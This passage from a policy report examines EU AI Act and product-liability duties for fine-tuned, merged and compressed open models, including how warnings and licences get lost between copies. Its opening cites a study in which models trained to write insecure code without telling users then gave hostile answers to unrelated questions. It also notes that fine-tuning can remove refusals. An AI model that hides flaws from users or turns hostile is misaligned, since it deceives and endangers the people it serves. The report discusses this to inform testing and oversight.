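Fine-tuning can have stranger side effects than the loss of some refusals. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then also gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. The training data was deliberately flawed, so we can infer little about how often fine-tuning on ordinary discharge letters would do damage. But the result does show that a company can't assume a narrow change will have only narrow effects.

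These studies are a reason for the letter company to run its own tests, but it should not copy their rates into its log. The company would fine-tune on old letters to reduce omissions, and this might well work, but the model might also learn the habits of hurried doctors, including leaving out allergies. The company should therefore retest omissions and refusals after fine-tuning, and include requests unrelated to letters if users can type freely.

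The original provider can't do this testing, because it doesn't have the modified model. The Commission justifies moving duties to large modifiers on similar grounds, arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a change affects systemic risk. The argument applies to small modifiers too, at least for hazards in their own products. No provider could have tested the effect of one hospital's letters, although OpenAI's simulated attack on gpt-oss suggests that providers can anticipate some of the worst modifications.

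One alternative is to judge a modified model by how its behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to do this. Evaluators can compare the modified model with the original directly, either by overall capabilities or answer by answer. They can also estimate the change from indirect measures, such as the computing power and data used to make it.

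Directly comparing the modified model with the original would catch a small change that removes a safeguard. But it would cost more, and a company couldn't know whether it had become a provider until it had finished the work. It can calculate a count of operations on the first day. The Commission's choice to use that count is defensible for deciding who files documents with the AI Office, provided nobody treats it as a safety test. A hazard log needs a stricter rule, under which any change to the weights reopens every entry whose evidence came from the old weights.

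### How documentation gets lost between copies

Several people often modify an open model in turn. Suppose a provider publishes a model with a card warning that it loses details in long documents, under a licence that forbids medical advice without professional review. A developer fine-tunes it on medical text and uploads the result with a shorter card. Someone else merges that model with another, names only one of the two source models and releases the result under a permissive licence. A third person compresses the merged model to run on a cheaper computer and leaves the card template blank. The letter company finds this last version, which performs well on medical questions, and has no way to learn about the warning or the condition on medical use.

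Nobody in this chain needs to have hidden anything. Each developer may have documented its own change as well as it thought necessary, and each probably fell far below the one-third threshold. Successive companies can even add a great deal of training without any of them becoming a provider. If each of three modifiers adds just under a third of the computing power used to train the model it downloaded, the last model has had nearly (4/3)<sup>3</sup>, or 2.4 times, the original amount. Few modifiers train on that scale today, but the test applies to each modifier separately.

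Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face, where uploaders fill in each model's details by hand. More than half of the fields for the licence and method of modification were empty, including for some widely downloaded models.

The researchers trained a program to fill in the gaps from each model's configuration file, which software needs in order to load the model, and from its tags. This let them trace many more chains:

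| | From the uploaders' own labels | After the program filled the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with a traceable method of modification | 31,795 | 131,788 |
| Chains with a traceable licence | 60,965 | 131,356 |
| Share of licence patterns that are incompatible | 34.8% | 36.8% |

An integrator relying on the labels alone could have traced how the models were modified in only about a quarter of the chains. The figures in the last column include the program's predictions, so some chains will contain wrong labels. However, the predictions hardly affect the share of incompatible licences, which was already 34.8% without them.

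"Incompatible" means that a modified model carries a licence that its parent's terms don't allow. In the most common type of conflict, 40% to 45% of the total, a developer took a model restricted to non-commercial use and released a version for commercial use. In about 19%, a licence without AI-specific restrictions replaced one that had them. This second type matters most for safety, because providers often use such restrictions to list the uses they consider dangerous.

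A restriction in the original licence still binds the letter company even if the person who uploaded the compressed file left it out, because that person couldn't grant rights they didn't have. The company may therefore be breaking the licence without knowing. Ajibode and colleagues found that modified models also often drop general settings from the configuration file, such as the one that controls how random the answers are. The original provider's test results with those settings may then not apply.

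Software developers have partly solved this problem with a *bill of materials*, a list of every component in a program and its version. Ajibode and colleagues hope that programs like theirs can help generate one for each model automatically. The letter company could then see that its file descends from a model with a warning about long documents. It would still have to find out whether the merging and compression had made the omissions worse, because a list of earlier models can't show that.

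Until such lists are common, the simplest control is for integrators to download models from the original provider and make any changes in-house. An integrator that must use someone else's version should reject any file whose parent models it can't identify, even if that file scores best in tests.

### Duties for modifiers and hosting sites

In 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, proposed a division of duties for open models. Srikumar, Chang and Chmielinski, who wrote the proposal, distinguish the provider, the *adapter* that modifies the model, the hosting service that distributes it and the application developer. They say, broadly, that each should take the precautions that suit its position and share information with the others.

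Treating adapters and hosting services as separate parties is the useful part. A provider can test a model before releasing it, and an application developer can test its own product, but the warning about long documents was lost between those two stages. The adapter was best placed to keep it. A hosting site could also help with little effort by refusing uploads with an empty licence field, or by showing the parent model's warnings on the page of every version derived from it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a site that merely hosts a model isn't its provider, so the Act's duties for model providers don't require it to do either.

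The proposal is voluntary, and hobbyists who compress models may never hear of it. The hosting sites are the better place to start, since there are few of them and most people who adapt models have to use one.

### Who pays when the model was free

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the letter company builds such a model into a product it sells, the company can be liable for a defect in the model, but the injured patient can't use the directive against the model's developer.

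If the model came from a volunteer project and the software company goes bankrupt, the patient can't seek compensation from the model's provider instead. The remaining sources are any insurance the software company and the hospital hold and perhaps the hospital itself, under national law. A hospital that buys an application built on a free model should therefore ask to see the software company's insurance policy.

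The outcome is less certain when a large company gives its weights away. If it does so to attract customers to its paid hosting, a court could decide that it was acting commercially even though the download was free. The conditions for the AI Act's exemption don't settle this, because they belong to a different law.

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. They have a defence if the defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect, such as a car's brakes when only the seats were replaced. This defence is hard to apply to fine-tuning, which can change weights throughout a model, so that no part is clearly unaffected.

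The letter company can prepare for that dispute by keeping the original model file alongside its own version. If a patient is harmed, an expert can run the same record through both models, many times if the answers vary. If the original omits the allergy just as often, the company has evidence that its fine-tuning didn't cause the omission. It would still be liable to the patient for selling the finished application, but it would have a better claim against a commercial provider.
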